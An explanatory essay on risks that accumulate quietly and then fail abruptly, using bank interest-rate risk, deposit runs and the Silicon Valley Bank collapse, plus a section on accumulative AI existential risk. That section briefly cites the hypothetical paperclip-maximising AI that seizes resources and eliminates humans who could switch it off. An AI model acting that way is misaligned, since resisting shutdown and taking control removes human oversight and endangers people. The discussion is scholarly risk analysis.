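# Risks that build slowly and fail suddenly: interest-rate risk in banks, AI risk, and how supervisors could detect them early

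## What it means for a risk to build slowly and fail suddenly

Some organisations fail within days after years in which little seemed to be wrong. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender that collapsed in March 2023, is the best-documented recent case. Such failures are hard for supervisors to handle because supervisors mostly watch measures and step in when one looks bad, and in these cases the measures look bad too late. A supervisor is any body or team whose job is to check that an organisation keeps its risks within bounds, such as a bank examiner, a government regulator, or an internal team that oversees what a company's engineers build.

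A risk that builds slowly and fails suddenly has four parts. The *accumulating exposure* is a vulnerability that grows over time and does little visible harm until something sets it off. The *headline measure* is the number that managers and supervisors look at first, and it does not reflect the exposure as it grows. The *threshold* is the point past which the organisation fails, and where it lies depends partly on how other people behave. The *trigger* is the event that turns the exposure into a failure.

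### Small triggers and large failures

The beams of a wooden balcony can rot where they enter the wall while the paint looks fresh and the boards feel firm. People stand on it safely for ten years, until one evening a thirteenth guest joins the dozen already there and it collapses. That guest's weight had almost nothing to do with it. The collapse depended on how far the rot had gone, and the injuries depended on how many people were on the balcony and how high up they were. The same step would have done no harm ten years earlier, and if that guest had stayed indoors, the balcony would probably have collapsed at another party.

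*Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (Bernanke, 2012) applies this distinction between triggers and vulnerabilities to the financial crisis of 2007–09. Ben Bernanke chaired the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, throughout the crisis. The best-known trigger was the trouble in subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. According to data from the time, these loans totaled well under $1 trillion in 2007, with potential losses in the hundreds of billions. It is not unusual for world stock markets to lose more on paper in one day than subprime loans lost in the whole crisis, usually with little effect.

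Bernanke did not think the size of the trigger explained the crisis, even if the trigger was the fall in US house prices. That fall had wiped out nearly $7 trillion by the time he spoke, but much of it came after September 2008, so it was more a result of the crisis than a cause. The collapse of dot-com shares a few years earlier had destroyed over $8 trillion of paper wealth and was followed by only a short, mild recession. He thought the difference was who bore the losses. Dot-com losses were spread across many kinds of investor, while mortgage losses fell heavily on banks, broker-dealers and investment vehicles that had borrowed a great deal. Some of them had to sell assets quickly at whatever price they could get.

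Two episodes are a small sample, and Bernanke was explaining them with hindsight. Still, one good counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a bigger shock makes a bigger crisis.

Supervisors can look for weaknesses without predicting what will trigger a failure, just as an inspector can drill into a balcony's beam without knowing which guest will step onto it. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) relies on the same distinction between shocks, which are inherently hard to predict, and vulnerabilities, which supervisors can follow as they build up or recede.

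### What the headline measure leaves out

A risk can build unnoticed when the usual measure of safety looks healthy, because nobody sees a reason to investigate further. For banks, that measure is the capital ratio, which is roughly the share of a bank's assets covered by its owners' money, its cushion against losses. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve found these ratios near historic highs. It also found that the losses banks would show if they valued their fixed-rate assets at current prices were still sizable, and sensitive to changes in long-term interest rates. Both can be true because the ratios leave out many such losses, for accounting reasons that the next section explains. The Federal Reserve judged the banking system sound overall, and these findings don't contradict that. But a supervisor who read only the capital ratio would not know about the losses.

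A growing risk can also stay hidden when the system absorbs small problems. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes how decades of deregulation let banks run down their cash reserves. A bank that overstretched itself could borrow from another, so shortages did not turn into failures that could have prompted stricter rules. The system was robust against outside shocks up to a point, but supervisors never saw the small accidents they might have learned from.

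### A threshold that depends on other people

A bank's strength, unlike a balcony's, depends partly on what people think of it. A bank takes money that depositors and lenders can pull out at short notice and puts it into loans and bonds that pay out over years, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Anyone with money in it therefore has to think about what everyone else will do. Bernanke notes that a panic can start even when short-term lenders still have confidence in the borrower, if they worry that other lenders will lose it.

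The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of situation with a simple mathematical model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His model calculates how many people end up acting from the spread of thresholds in the group.

In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 acts first, which prompts the person at 1, then the person at 2, and so on until all 100 have acted. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the person at 0 would act, because nobody else would respond to just one person acting. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey that measured only the average would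 not distinguish the two cases.

The visible state of a system can be a poor guide to how close it is to sudden change. Experiments on how committed minorities change a group's habits also suggest this. According to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, a minority of 22 or 23 percent would look like a failure to its own members, because its effect hardly differs from that of a 10 percent minority. In one case, a group with no converts needed only one more member to change the outcome.

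In these settings, the researcher knows who belongs to the group and, in the model, each person's threshold. Nobody has this information about a bank's depositors. Bernanke recalls that before 2008, US supervisors concentrated on the soundness of individual firms and markets, and that no government body had the mandate or enough authority to limit risks arising from how firms behaved together. Standard market indicators largely failed to forecast how abruptly conditions would worsen.

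### Indicators and stress tests

A *leading indicator* changes before a failure, and a *lagging indicator* changes only afterwards. For bad mortgage lending, the number of foreclosures is a lagging indicator, because by the time it rises, lenders have already made the loans and borrowers have stopped paying. The care lenders take in granting loans is a leading indicator, and it had deteriorated markedly before the crisis. The same measure can be a lagging indicator of one failure and a leading indicator of another. Foreclosures began rising in 2007, after the bad lending but before the panic of autumn 2008, so they were a leading indicator of the panic, though a late one.

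A *stress test* checks whether an organisation would survive a specified shock. For the balcony, this means loading it with sandbags while nobody is underneath. Vredenburgh explains that central banks use such tests to estimate how a sudden change in an important financial variable would affect a bank's holdings, and whether the bank could still meet its requirements for capital and ready cash. The result covers only the specified shock, but running the test can also reveal unexpected problems. The Federal Reserve's stress tests of spring 2009 helped to restore confidence in US banks, by Bernanke's account, and they also showed that many firms could not produce timely, accurate figures on what they stood to lose if a trading partner failed.

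### Four kinds of blind spot

A *blind spot* is a risk that supervisors miss. They can miss risks for quite different reasons, which call for very different remedies. Bernanke's history of the crisis includes an example of each reason, although he does not sort them this way.

- The risk is unmeasured. By 2007 a good deal of lending had moved to "shadow banks", firms and markets that did a bank's work outside the rules for banks. Many did not have to report data that would have revealed their positions. The remedy is to collect the data, though that presupposes that someone suspects the risk. The Federal Reserve concedes that its current framework does not capture some risks that are novel or hard to quantify.
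- The risk is measured wrongly. Rating agencies graded mortgage securities with faulty models and under conflicts of interest, and investors often made no distinctions among securities with the top grade. This can be worse than having no number, because a reassuring figure gives people a reason to stop looking. Here the measure itself has to change.
- The risk is never tested. Investors and regulators widely believed that safeguards such as collateral would protect shadow banks from runs. The belief was reasonable on paper. Then lenders began to fear that they would end up holding the collateral and have to sell it into a falling market, and some simply pulled out. The crisis was the first serious trial of the safeguards, and a stress test would have been a cheaper one.
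- The risk is known and not acted on. Regulators had in some cases recognised that large firms could not keep track of their own risks, and Bernanke says they did not press hard enough for repairs. Better indicators do nothing for this kind of blind spot. It takes a rule that says who must do what once a warning arrives.

The kinds overlap in practice. For instance, a risk that looks small because it was measured wrongly is unlikely to be tested.

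### Accumulative risk from AI

Philosophers have found the same pattern in arguments about existential risk from artificial intelligence, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause such an outcome.

The *decisive* hypothesis is that an AI catastrophe would be an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by an AI far more capable than people. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which seizes the world's resources and gets rid of the humans who might switch it off. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions from AI build up over time and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

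In Kasirzadeh's account of the accumulative path, many different AI systems each cause local trouble, for example in the labour market or in political debate. The trouble spreads along particular connections between economic, political and military systems, whereas a superintelligent machine could reach nearly everything at once. Disruptions from separate sources then combine and amplify one another. As they accumulate, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disturbance becomes more likely to add to the instability than to fade. Past some critical point, a modest disturbance is enough to make the whole system fail.

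Her worked example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has wrecked public debate, attackers exploit badly secured household devices, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, false stories that people have long absorbed lead to unrest, and governments with crises at home cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The example illustrates well how harms compound, but it is less useful for showing how a small trigger can have a large effect. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, and we cannot tell from the story how much of the damage comes from the years of build-up.

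Kasirzadeh shows that a coherent causal route to collapse could start from harms people usually treat as ethical or social problems, without requiring superintelligence. That is a good reason to stop studying the two sorts of risk in isolation, which she thinks leaves blind spots where risks can accumulate unnoticed. But her argument is not evidence that the world is on this route. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, says that methods for quantifying the risk are still missing, and leaves computer simulations to future work. She also sees no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That answers people who would dismiss it out of hand, but she does not estimate the probability of either.

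The claim that the collapse would be unrecoverable is probably the hardest part to defend, because civilisations have collapsed before and humanity carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which went from a regional outbreak to a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but not that the damage lasts. The four-part pattern does not depend on this claim, however, since a hospital or a bank can fail suddenly after a slow build-up whether or not humanity's future is at stake. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, which covers catastrophes that are less than existential.

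Vredenburgh takes financial crises as the model case of accumulative risk. The precautionary principle tells decision-makers, roughly, to avoid policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. She points out that each decision to deploy another AI system adds very little risk, so no single decision triggers the principle, even where the whole series would. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne grant the point as a matter of politics. They argue that, in principle, a rising risk must eventually cross whatever level the principle allows, and that an assessment of each year's deployment should also count against it the later deployment that it makes harder to reverse. Both sides can be right, because a limit that exists in principle is of little use to a supervisor who cannot tell when the risk has crossed it.

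Two AI exposures within single organisations matter for the comparison with banks. One is growing dependence on AI systems already in use, and the other is the weakening of the human oversight that should catch those systems' mistakes. Both can grow while the systems work well, and both already appear in the literature. The European Central Bank's (ECB) *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers amplifies operational risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists among the accumulative risks of AI a dependence that leaves people less able to do the thinking themselves.

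## How rising interest rates can leave a bank open to a run

Bond prices fall when interest rates rise. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a ten-year bond that pays $3 a year, when the going rate is 3 percent, and soon afterwards the rate rises to 4 percent. New $100 bonds now pay $4 a year, so an investor who wants to sell the old bond has to accept about $91.90, the price at which it also returns 4 percent a year. The borrower has not missed a payment and is still fully expected to repay the $100 at the end, so the loss comes entirely from the change in rates. The loss would be larger on a thirty-year bond, whose owner receives the low payments for longer, and tiny on a bond with a month to run.

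### Duration

*Duration* is the approximate percentage fall in an asset's value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. The ten-year bond has a duration of about 8.5, which puts its price after a one-point rise at $91.50, slightly too low. The error arises because duration treats the link between rates and prices as a straight line. The real link is a curve, and each further rise in rates takes a little less off the price than the one before. A second term, *convexity*, corrects for most of this:

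change in price ÷ price ≈ −D × Δy + ½ × C × (Δy)²

Here D is the duration, C is the convexity and Δy is the change in rates as a decimal, so 0.02 for two points. The ten-year bond has a convexity of about 87. For a two-point rise, the first term gives a fall of 17.1 percent and the second adds back 1.7 percent. The estimated fall is therefore 15.3 percent, and the exact figure is 15.4. The duration term is much larger than the convexity term, so the example below ignores convexity.

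### Two ways to measure the same bank

A hypothetical bank has assets of 100. It keeps 25 in cash, which earns the current market rate, and 75 in fixed-rate bonds with a duration of 8, so its assets have an average duration of 6. It owes its depositors 92. The remaining 8 is equity, the owners' money.

The *economic value of equity* is the present value of a bank's assets minus the present value of its liabilities. Calculating it requires an estimate of the duration of deposits too. Customers can withdraw their deposits at any time, but most leave them for years and accept less than the market rate. If market rates rise by one percentage point and the bank raises its deposit rate by only 0.15 points, it saves 0.85 points a year. Over about six years, that adds up to roughly 5 percent of the deposit. The rate rise has therefore reduced the value of the bank's liability by about 5 percent,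 which gives the deposit a duration of about 5. Unlike a bond's duration, which follows largely from its contract, this figure is a guess based on how people will behave.

With a deposit duration of 5, each one-point rise in interest rates lowers the value of the assets by 6 and the value of the deposits by 4.6 (5 percent of 92), so the bank loses 1.4. If no depositors leave, its economic value of equity is 6.6 after a rise of one point, 5.2 after two and 3.8 after three.

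*Net interest income* is the interest a bank receives minus the interest it pays, usually over the next year or so. Suppose rates rise by two percentage points. The bank's cash earns 0.5 more a year, and its bonds pay the same as before. The bank raises its deposit rate by 0.3 points, which costs it about 0.28. Its net interest income therefore rises by 0.22, while its economic value falls by 2.8. The two figures differ because the first covers one year, while the second also counts the later years in which the bank will still own bonds that pay the old rate.

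A manager who looks mainly at income can therefore welcome a rate rise that makes the bank weaker. Kline (2026) reports in *Banks shrug off impact of first rate hike in three years* that after the Federal Reserve raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point in September 2026, some bankers said the move could help near-term profits. They may well have been right. Drechsler, Savov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deposit Franchise Runs* that US banks' interest margins rose slightly in the year before March 2023, even though short-term rates climbed by nearly five percentage points and the banks' long-term assets lost a great deal of value.

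### How losses stay out of reported equity

Accounting rules make the loss harder to see. Under *held-to-maturity accounting*, a bank that intends to keep bonds until they mature can report them at amortised cost, which is roughly what it paid for them, adjusted gradually towards the amount it will be repaid. Falls in market value then do not reduce its reported equity. If it classes the bonds as available for sale, it must report them at market value, and the losses do reduce reported equity. But at the time of the 2023 failures, all but the largest US banks could choose to leave these losses out of the capital ratios that supervisors watched. Banks also report most ordinary loans without adjusting their value for changes in market rates.

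If the invented bank classes all 75 of its bonds as held to maturity, a three-point rise in interest rates cuts their market value to 57 while its reported equity stays at 8. The rule is sensible for bonds the bank keeps to the end, because they will pay in full even if their price falls before then. But the bank can keep them only if withdrawals don't force it to sell. The rule also lets banks improve their accounts without reducing their risk. Granja, Jiang and colleagues document in *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* that US banks moved securities from available for sale to held to maturity, which made their reported equity less sensitive to interest rates but left the bonds just as sensitive.

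### When depositors leave

After the three-point rise, the invented bank's assets are worth 82 and it owes its depositors 92, so it could not repay everyone even if it sold everything it had. Its economic value is still 3.8, because the deposits have a present value of only 78.2 as long as customers stay and accept low rates. That gain of 13.8 on the deposits keeps the bank solvent. But a customer who withdraws $100 gets the full $100, not the $85 at which the bank valued the debt, so withdrawals reduce the gain on the deposits without reducing the loss on the bonds.

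| Rise in rates | Value of assets | Economic value if no one leaves | Economic value if everyone leaves | Share of deposits whose departure makes the bank insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8 | 8 | No run is large enough |
| 1 point | 94 | 6.6 | 2 | No run is large enough |
| 2 points | 88 | 5.2 | −4 | About 57% |
| 3 points | 82 | 3.8 | −10 | About 28% |

The last column shows the run threshold, which is the bank's economic value if no one leaves divided by the gain on all its deposits. At two points that is 5.2 divided by 9.2, and at three points it is 3.8 divided by 13.8. The bank's economic value falls by 1.4 with every point, which looks fairly mild, but its protection against a run falls much faster. After a one-point rise the bank can survive the loss of every depositor, while after a three-point rise it cannot survive the loss of a third of them.

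The bank's accounts would give almost no warning, even during the run. After the three-point rise, suppose customers withdraw 25, just short of the threshold. The bank pays them from its cash and sells no bonds. It now reports bonds of 75, deposits of 67 and equity of 8. Because its assets have shrunk, its equity has risen from 8 percent of assets to 10.7 percent. But its bonds are worth 57 and its remaining deposits have a present value of 56.95, so its economic value is almost zero. If another customer withdraws money, the bank must sell bonds for 76 cents on the dollar. Selling some bonds also makes it harder to claim that it intends to keep the rest. If it then has to report all its bonds at market value, its reported equity falls from 8 to −10.

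The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits and takes over failed banks, covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Customers below that limit can safely ignore the bank's health, so the likely size of a run depends on how much of the money is uninsured. After a rate rise of three percentage points, the invented bank would survive losing all its uninsured deposits if they made up 20 percent of the total, but not if they made up 90 percent.

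Past the threshold, a bank with the same balance sheet can survive or fail, depending on what its uninsured depositors expect one another to do. If they expect the others to stay, they have little reason to leave, and the bank stays solvent. If they expect a large run, each does better to withdraw first, and the bank fails.

### The number that someone has to assume

The calculations so far assume a deposit duration of 5. If an analyst expects customers to demand better rates sooner and uses 3 instead, the gain on deposits falls from 4.6 to 2.76 for each point that rates rise. If no one leaves, the bank's economic value is then 4.8 after a one-point rise, 1.5 after two points and −1.7 after three, so a three-point rise makes it insolvent even without a run. After a two-point rise, losing about 28 percent of its deposits would make it insolvent, compared with 57 percent when the duration is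 5.

The analysts can disagree without either being careless, because deposit duration depends on how customers will behave at rates they may not have faced for years, and a period of low rates gives little evidence about that. The choice of duration can turn a solvent bank into an insolvent one on paper, so the second kind of blind spot, a risk that someone measures wrongly, could easily occur here. The column for a full run doesn't depend on this choice. If all depositors withdraw at face value, no gain on deposits remains, and the result is −10 at three points whichever analyst is right.

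### How fragile US banks were in 2023

On 13 March 2023, three days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) released *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, which estimated the losses at every US bank. They used the reports that banks file with regulators, which group loans and securities by the time left until they fall due or their interest rate resets. They took each bank's holdings from early 2022 and marked down each maturity group by the fall in the price of US government bonds of similar maturity over the following year. They scaled that fall for mortgages and mortgage-backed bonds, using the price of a traded mortgage fund. The method covered about 72 percent of the banks' $24 trillion in assets, and they left the rest at its reported value.

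They found that the assets were worth $2.2 trillion less than the value recorded on the banks' books, a gap equal to 96 percent of all the capital the banks had held before rates rose. The average bank's assets had lost about 10 percent of their value, and assets at the worst-hit 5 percent of banks had lost about 20 percent.

The total is uncertain, mostly because of mortgages. Many homeowners repay early, so a thirty-year mortgage usually behaves like a shorter one, although they have less reason to repay early once rates have risen. When Jiang and colleagues used the trading prices of actual mortgage pools, their estimate fell but still exceeded $1 trillion. Flannery and Sorescu estimated about $1.1 trillion. A higher estimate comes from 62 banks that publish the duration of their assets, which averaged 4.6. With a two-point rise in rates and $24 trillion in assets, that duration implies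 a loss of about $2.2 trillion again. Derivatives that pay out when rates rise could have covered some of the loss, but Granja and colleagues found that they protected only about 6 percent of the banking system's assets. Even the low estimates amount to around half of the banks' capital.

Losses of this size do not by themselves cause a run, so the four economists also tested what would happen if uninsured depositors withdrew their money. For each bank, they took the market value of its assets, subtracted the uninsured deposits withdrawn, and checked whether the rest would cover all the insured deposits. Before rates rose, every bank passed even if all the uninsured money left, but by early 2023 the results were quite different.

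| Share of uninsured deposits that leave | Banks that fail the test | Their combined assets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | about $210 billion |
| 30% | 106 | about $250 billion |
| 50% | 186 | about $300 billion |
| 100% | 1,619 | $4.9 trillion |

The test assumes that banks can sell everything at market prices, with no discount for selling quickly, which makes it easier to pass. It also leaves out the gain on cheap deposits that stay, which makes it harder to pass. If all its uninsured depositors ran, the invented bank would pass after a one-point rise in interest rates, because 94 covers 92, but fail after a two-point rise.

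Failing the test means a run could bring the bank down, but Jiang and colleagues stress that they cannot say how likely such a run was. By early 2024, only a few of the banks they had identified had failed. Their ranking of banks is probably more useful to a supervisor than their count. They found that the size of a bank's losses alone was a poor guide to its vulnerability. More than 500 banks had lost a larger share of their assets than Silicon Valley Bank, which stood out for its uninsured deposits.

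They also show with a small model that a bank can hedge its interest-rate risk perfectly on paper and still fall to a run. In their example, a bank holds $10 billion in cash and $90 billion in government bonds that pay 3 percent forever. It owes $90 billion to depositors who accept 3 percent indefinitely. When the market rate rises from 3 to 4 percent, the bonds and the debt to depositors both lose a quarter of their value, so the bank's economic value stays at $10 billion. But $80 billion of the deposits are uninsured. If half of that money is withdrawn, the bank must pay out $40 billion to settle a debt that was worth only $30 billion at the new rate, and the $10 billion difference wipes out its equity.

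The trigger for a run need not be related to interest rates. A follow-up paper, *Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility* (Matvos, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), examines losses on loans for offices and other commercial property. If the distress had come in early 2022, no bank would have faced failure, even in the paper's pessimistic scenarios. By 2024, after higher rates had reduced the value of banks' other assets, the same kind of distress could have put dozens to more than 300 smaller regional banks at risk of a run.

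### Whether deposits protect a bank

Drechsler, Savov, Schnabl and Wang roughly estimate that higher rates had cost US banks $1.7 trillion on long-term assets by March 2023, compared with equity of $2.2 trillion. Yet bank shares had moved more or less in line with the rest of the stock market until Silicon Valley Bank failed. The researchers think investors were taking into account the extra income that banks earn on deposits when rates rise. Historically, banks have passed on to depositors only about 40 percent of a rise in market rates, a share called the *deposit beta*. With rates up by five percentage points, a bank therefore earns three points more on each dollar of deposits. On $17 trillion of deposits, that comes to $510 billion a year, enough to make up the losses in a little over three years.

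The present value of such profits is the *deposit franchise*. Their formula for it is

DF = D × [(1 − β) × r − c] ÷ (r + δ)

where D is the amount of deposits, β is the deposit beta, r is the long-term interest rate, c is the yearly cost of running branches and accounts per dollar of deposits, and δ is the share of deposits that drains away each year in normal times. For the whole US system in late 2022 they use deposits of $17.5 trillion, a beta of 0.4, a rate of 4 percent, costs of 1.2 percent and a drain of 10 percent. The franchise comes out at $1.5 trillion. At the 1.5 percent rate of 2021 it had been worth about −$0.45 trillion, because the banks were paying to run accounts that earned them very little. The improvement is about as large as the loss on the assets.

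Drechsler and colleagues then estimated the value of the deposit franchise at each of 714 US banks with at least $1 billion in assets, using separate betas and costs for insured and uninsured deposits. That value rose from roughly zero in 2021 to 11 percent of assets just before the crisis, while the assets lost about 8 percent of their value. On this evidence, banks were well hedged as long as their depositors stayed. About half of the average bank's franchise value came from uninsured deposits, and the average bank had enough capital to survive losing that half. They conclude that fewer than 1 percent of banks were at risk of a run, essentially the ones that failed. They put the corresponding figure in Jiang and colleagues' work at one third.

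The gap is striking, given that both teams think cheap deposits offset losses on bonds and that the offset disappears if depositors run. They disagree about how much of the offset a supervisor should count before a run. Drechsler and colleagues count the insured part in full, since insured customers have no reason to run. Jiang and colleagues leave the offset out of their test of banks. They argue that betas from calm times could change sharply when a run is close, and that nobody has good evidence on what the remaining deposits would then be worth. Part of the gap also comes from the choice of banks. The median bank among Jiang and colleagues' 1,619 has assets of only $0.3 billion, too small for Drechsler and colleagues' sample.

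The small number of bank failures in 2023 is only weak evidence for Drechsler and colleagues, because the government stepped in. As Amit Seru, who is on the other side of the debate, notes in his lecture slides, the FDIC extended its protection to uninsured deposits, and a new lending programme let banks borrow against their securities at face value. Nobody knows how many banks would have failed otherwise. Drechsler and colleagues also wrote their first draft after the main failures, when it was easier to build a model that picks out the failed banks. Still, their central objection to the larger count seems right. A test that counts every loss on assets and no gain on insured deposits will flag many banks that are in little danger. In an example modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, Seru gives deposits a duration of 0.2, which is close to assuming that they offer no protection against rising rates.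 That assumption is reasonable when a bank's customers are about to leave together, but it is a poor one for a bank whose depositors are mostly small savers.

In Drechsler and colleagues' model, uninsured deposits are dangerous when the bank pays well below the market rate on them, because it comes to rely on profit that it would lose if depositors left. Citigroup had many uninsured deposits but paid close to the market rate on them, so it had little such profit to lose.

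Holding only short-term assets, whose value barely falls when rates rise, would protect a bank when rates rise but hurt it when they fall, because its income would shrink while the cost of its branches and accounts stayed the same. In the model, a bank that wants to be safe at any interest rate needs extra equity. For each dollar of deposits, the extra equity must equal the uninsured share multiplied by one minus the beta on uninsured deposits. If half of the bank's deposits are uninsured and their beta is 0.5, equity has to be about 20 percent of assets, or 9 percent if rates never go above 10 percent. The average bank in the sample had 10 percent.

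They suggest a middle way for supervisors who worry about runs: count the losses on assets in full, but offset them only with the gain on insured deposits. If half of the invented bank's deposits are insured, its value on this measure is 0.6 after a two-point rise in rates and −3.1 after a three-point rise. Its ordinary economic value after the three-point rise still looked comfortable at 3.8. The new measure also requires an assumption about how long deposits will stay, but only for insured customers, who are the least likely to leave.

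### Unrealised losses in 2026

Unrealised losses (paper losses) on securities at US banks rose from $326.7 billion to $486 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the latest FDIC figures, reported in EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (2026). Over the same quarter, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds climbed from 4.44 to 5.29 percent. The losses are the highest since the second quarter of 2024, though well below the $684 billion of the third quarter of 2023. The FDIC said that the industry's capital and liquidity remained strong.

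Banks have also become somewhat less exposed to another rise in interest rates. Long-term loans and securities peaked at 39.7 percent of their assets in late 2022 and had fallen to 33.0 percent by early 2026, according to the FDIC's *First Quarter 2026 Quarterly Banking Profile Statement on Results*. At community banks, the share was still 43.0 percent.

The $486 billion is not comparable with Jiang and colleagues' $2.2 trillion because it covers only securities, not fixed-rate loans. It also leaves out any gain on deposits, and a national total does not show which banks have both large losses and depositors who might leave. Much of the $486 billion is probably in held-to-maturity securities, where reported equity does not reflect it. At the end of 2025, these securities accounted for $207.4 billion (FDIC, *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2025*) of the $306.1 billion in total losses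 (FDIC, *Fourth Quarter 2025 Quarterly Banking Profile Opening Statement*). The losses that equity does reflect are also substantial, reaching 15 percent of core capital at a group of large regional banks in the third quarter of 2026 (Walker, 2026, *US regionals take $18bn AOCI hit in Q3*).

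## What supervisors saw at Silicon Valley Bank and why they acted late

Silicon Valley Bank owned long-dated bonds whose losses mostly stayed out of its reported equity, and nearly all of its deposits were above the insurance limit. Its customers were technology and life-science start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. In 2022 it served nearly half of all venture-backed US companies in those fields.

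Two official reviews describe what Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the first, published in April 2023. The second is *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). The OIG must investigate any failure that costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, and the FDIC estimated that this one cost about $16.1 billion.

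### Fast growth and good grades, 2017 to 2021

When interest rates were near zero, start-ups raised large sums and deposited them at the bank. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion at the end of 2021. Its holdings of securities rose from $23 billion to $125 billion over the same period, and it classed $98 billion of them as held to maturity. About 65 percent of those had more than five years left until maturity.

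The bank set limits on how far a change in interest rates could reduce its economic value of equity. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the Barr review, the bank had breached its long-term limits on and off since 2017. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but Barr's team found no evidence that the full board did. The board's statement of how much risk it would accept covered only net interest income, and its only scenario was a gradual one-percentage-point fall in rates.

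The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised the bank together with California's state regulator. US supervisors grade banks from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and also give an overall grade. From 2017 to 2021 they gave Silicon Valley Bank a 1 for liquidity and a 2, or satisfactory, for everything else. They kept the liquidity grade at 1 even after March 2019, when they formally criticised the bank's liquidity management and pointed out that its money came mainly from private equity and venture capital firms, which move large sums at irregular intervals.

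When the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve ranked the bank as low risk because start-ups were less exposed to lockdowns than hotels and restaurants. It cancelled five examinations of the bank in 2020. By the end of that year the bank had $113 billion in assets.

A new and larger team of supervisors took over in 2021. That November, it issued six formal findings from its first examination, which was of liquidity. The findings covered the bank's stress tests and its plans for raising emergency cash, among other things. In the same quarter, a Federal Reserve surveillance report noted that the bank had breached its limits on economic value of equity.

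### A year of rising rates

The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Silicon Valley Bank expected rates to fall again before long, and worried more about losing income if they fell than about further rises. That month it began removing its hedges, contracts that would have paid out as rates rose, and took the profit on them.

In April the bank responded to the breach of its limits by changing its model, without reducing its risk. It assumed that deposits would stay longer, which lengthened their duration and made the bank look less exposed to rising rates. The same assumption decided whether the invented bank in the previous section was solvent. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Barr review, describes the change as poorly supported. The bank had little history to go on, much of the money had only just arrived, and rising rates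 give customers a reason to move their deposits sooner.

In June 2022 the surveillance staff in Washington issued a special report on unrealised losses. Silicon Valley Bank was on its list of banks with the highest losses relative to core capital, and it was larger than any bank ranked above it. The staff warned that banks with many held-to-maturity bonds might have to sell them at sizable losses if depositors withdrew a lot of money. They also put the bank's parent company on a watch list of firms likely to be downgraded.

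From July, the bank had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of its own liquidity stress test, and it repeatedly fell short. At the end of August the shortfall was about $18 billion. The bank and its supervisors called it "operational", meaning the bank had the assets but had not yet arranged ways to turn them into cash quickly. In October the bank changed the test's assumptions, which lowered the requirement by roughly $13 billion.

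On 17 August 2022, supervisors cut the bank's grades for the first time in at least five years. They lowered the management and overall grades from 2 to 3, and the liquidity grade from 1 to 2, which was still satisfactory. They left the grade for sensitivity to market risk at 2. In their letter, they found the bank's bonds reassuring because cash and fixed-income securities made up 64 percent of assets and most of those securities had government backing. That backing protected the bank against default, but not against a fall in the bonds' price.

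In October the bank told supervisors that its net interest income would fall in the fourth quarter, though it had expected for months to gain from higher rates. On 15 November supervisors issued a finding that the bank's interest-rate modelling was unreliable. They also planned to lower its grade for market risk, but delayed telling the bank until they could issue all the new grades together in early 2023.

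| | End of 2021 | End of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealised losses on held-to-maturity securities | $1.3 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Unrealised losses on available-for-sale securities | $0.3 billion | $2.5 billion |

At the end of 2022 the bank reported equity of $15.5 billion. That figure left out the losses on its held-to-maturity securities, which alone were almost as large. More than 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured.

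The Federal Reserve's governors heard about Silicon Valley Bank on 14 February 2023, in a briefing on how rising rates were affecting certain banks. Staff used it as their example of a large bank in difficulty. Its unrealised losses had equalled 110 percent of its capital in the third quarter of 2022. As next steps, staff proposed training for examiners, an information session for the industry and articles.

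### The run

On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. The loss was only about an eighth of its equity, but the news drew attention to the much larger losses on the bonds it had kept. The same day, another Californian bank, Silvergate, said it was closing down.

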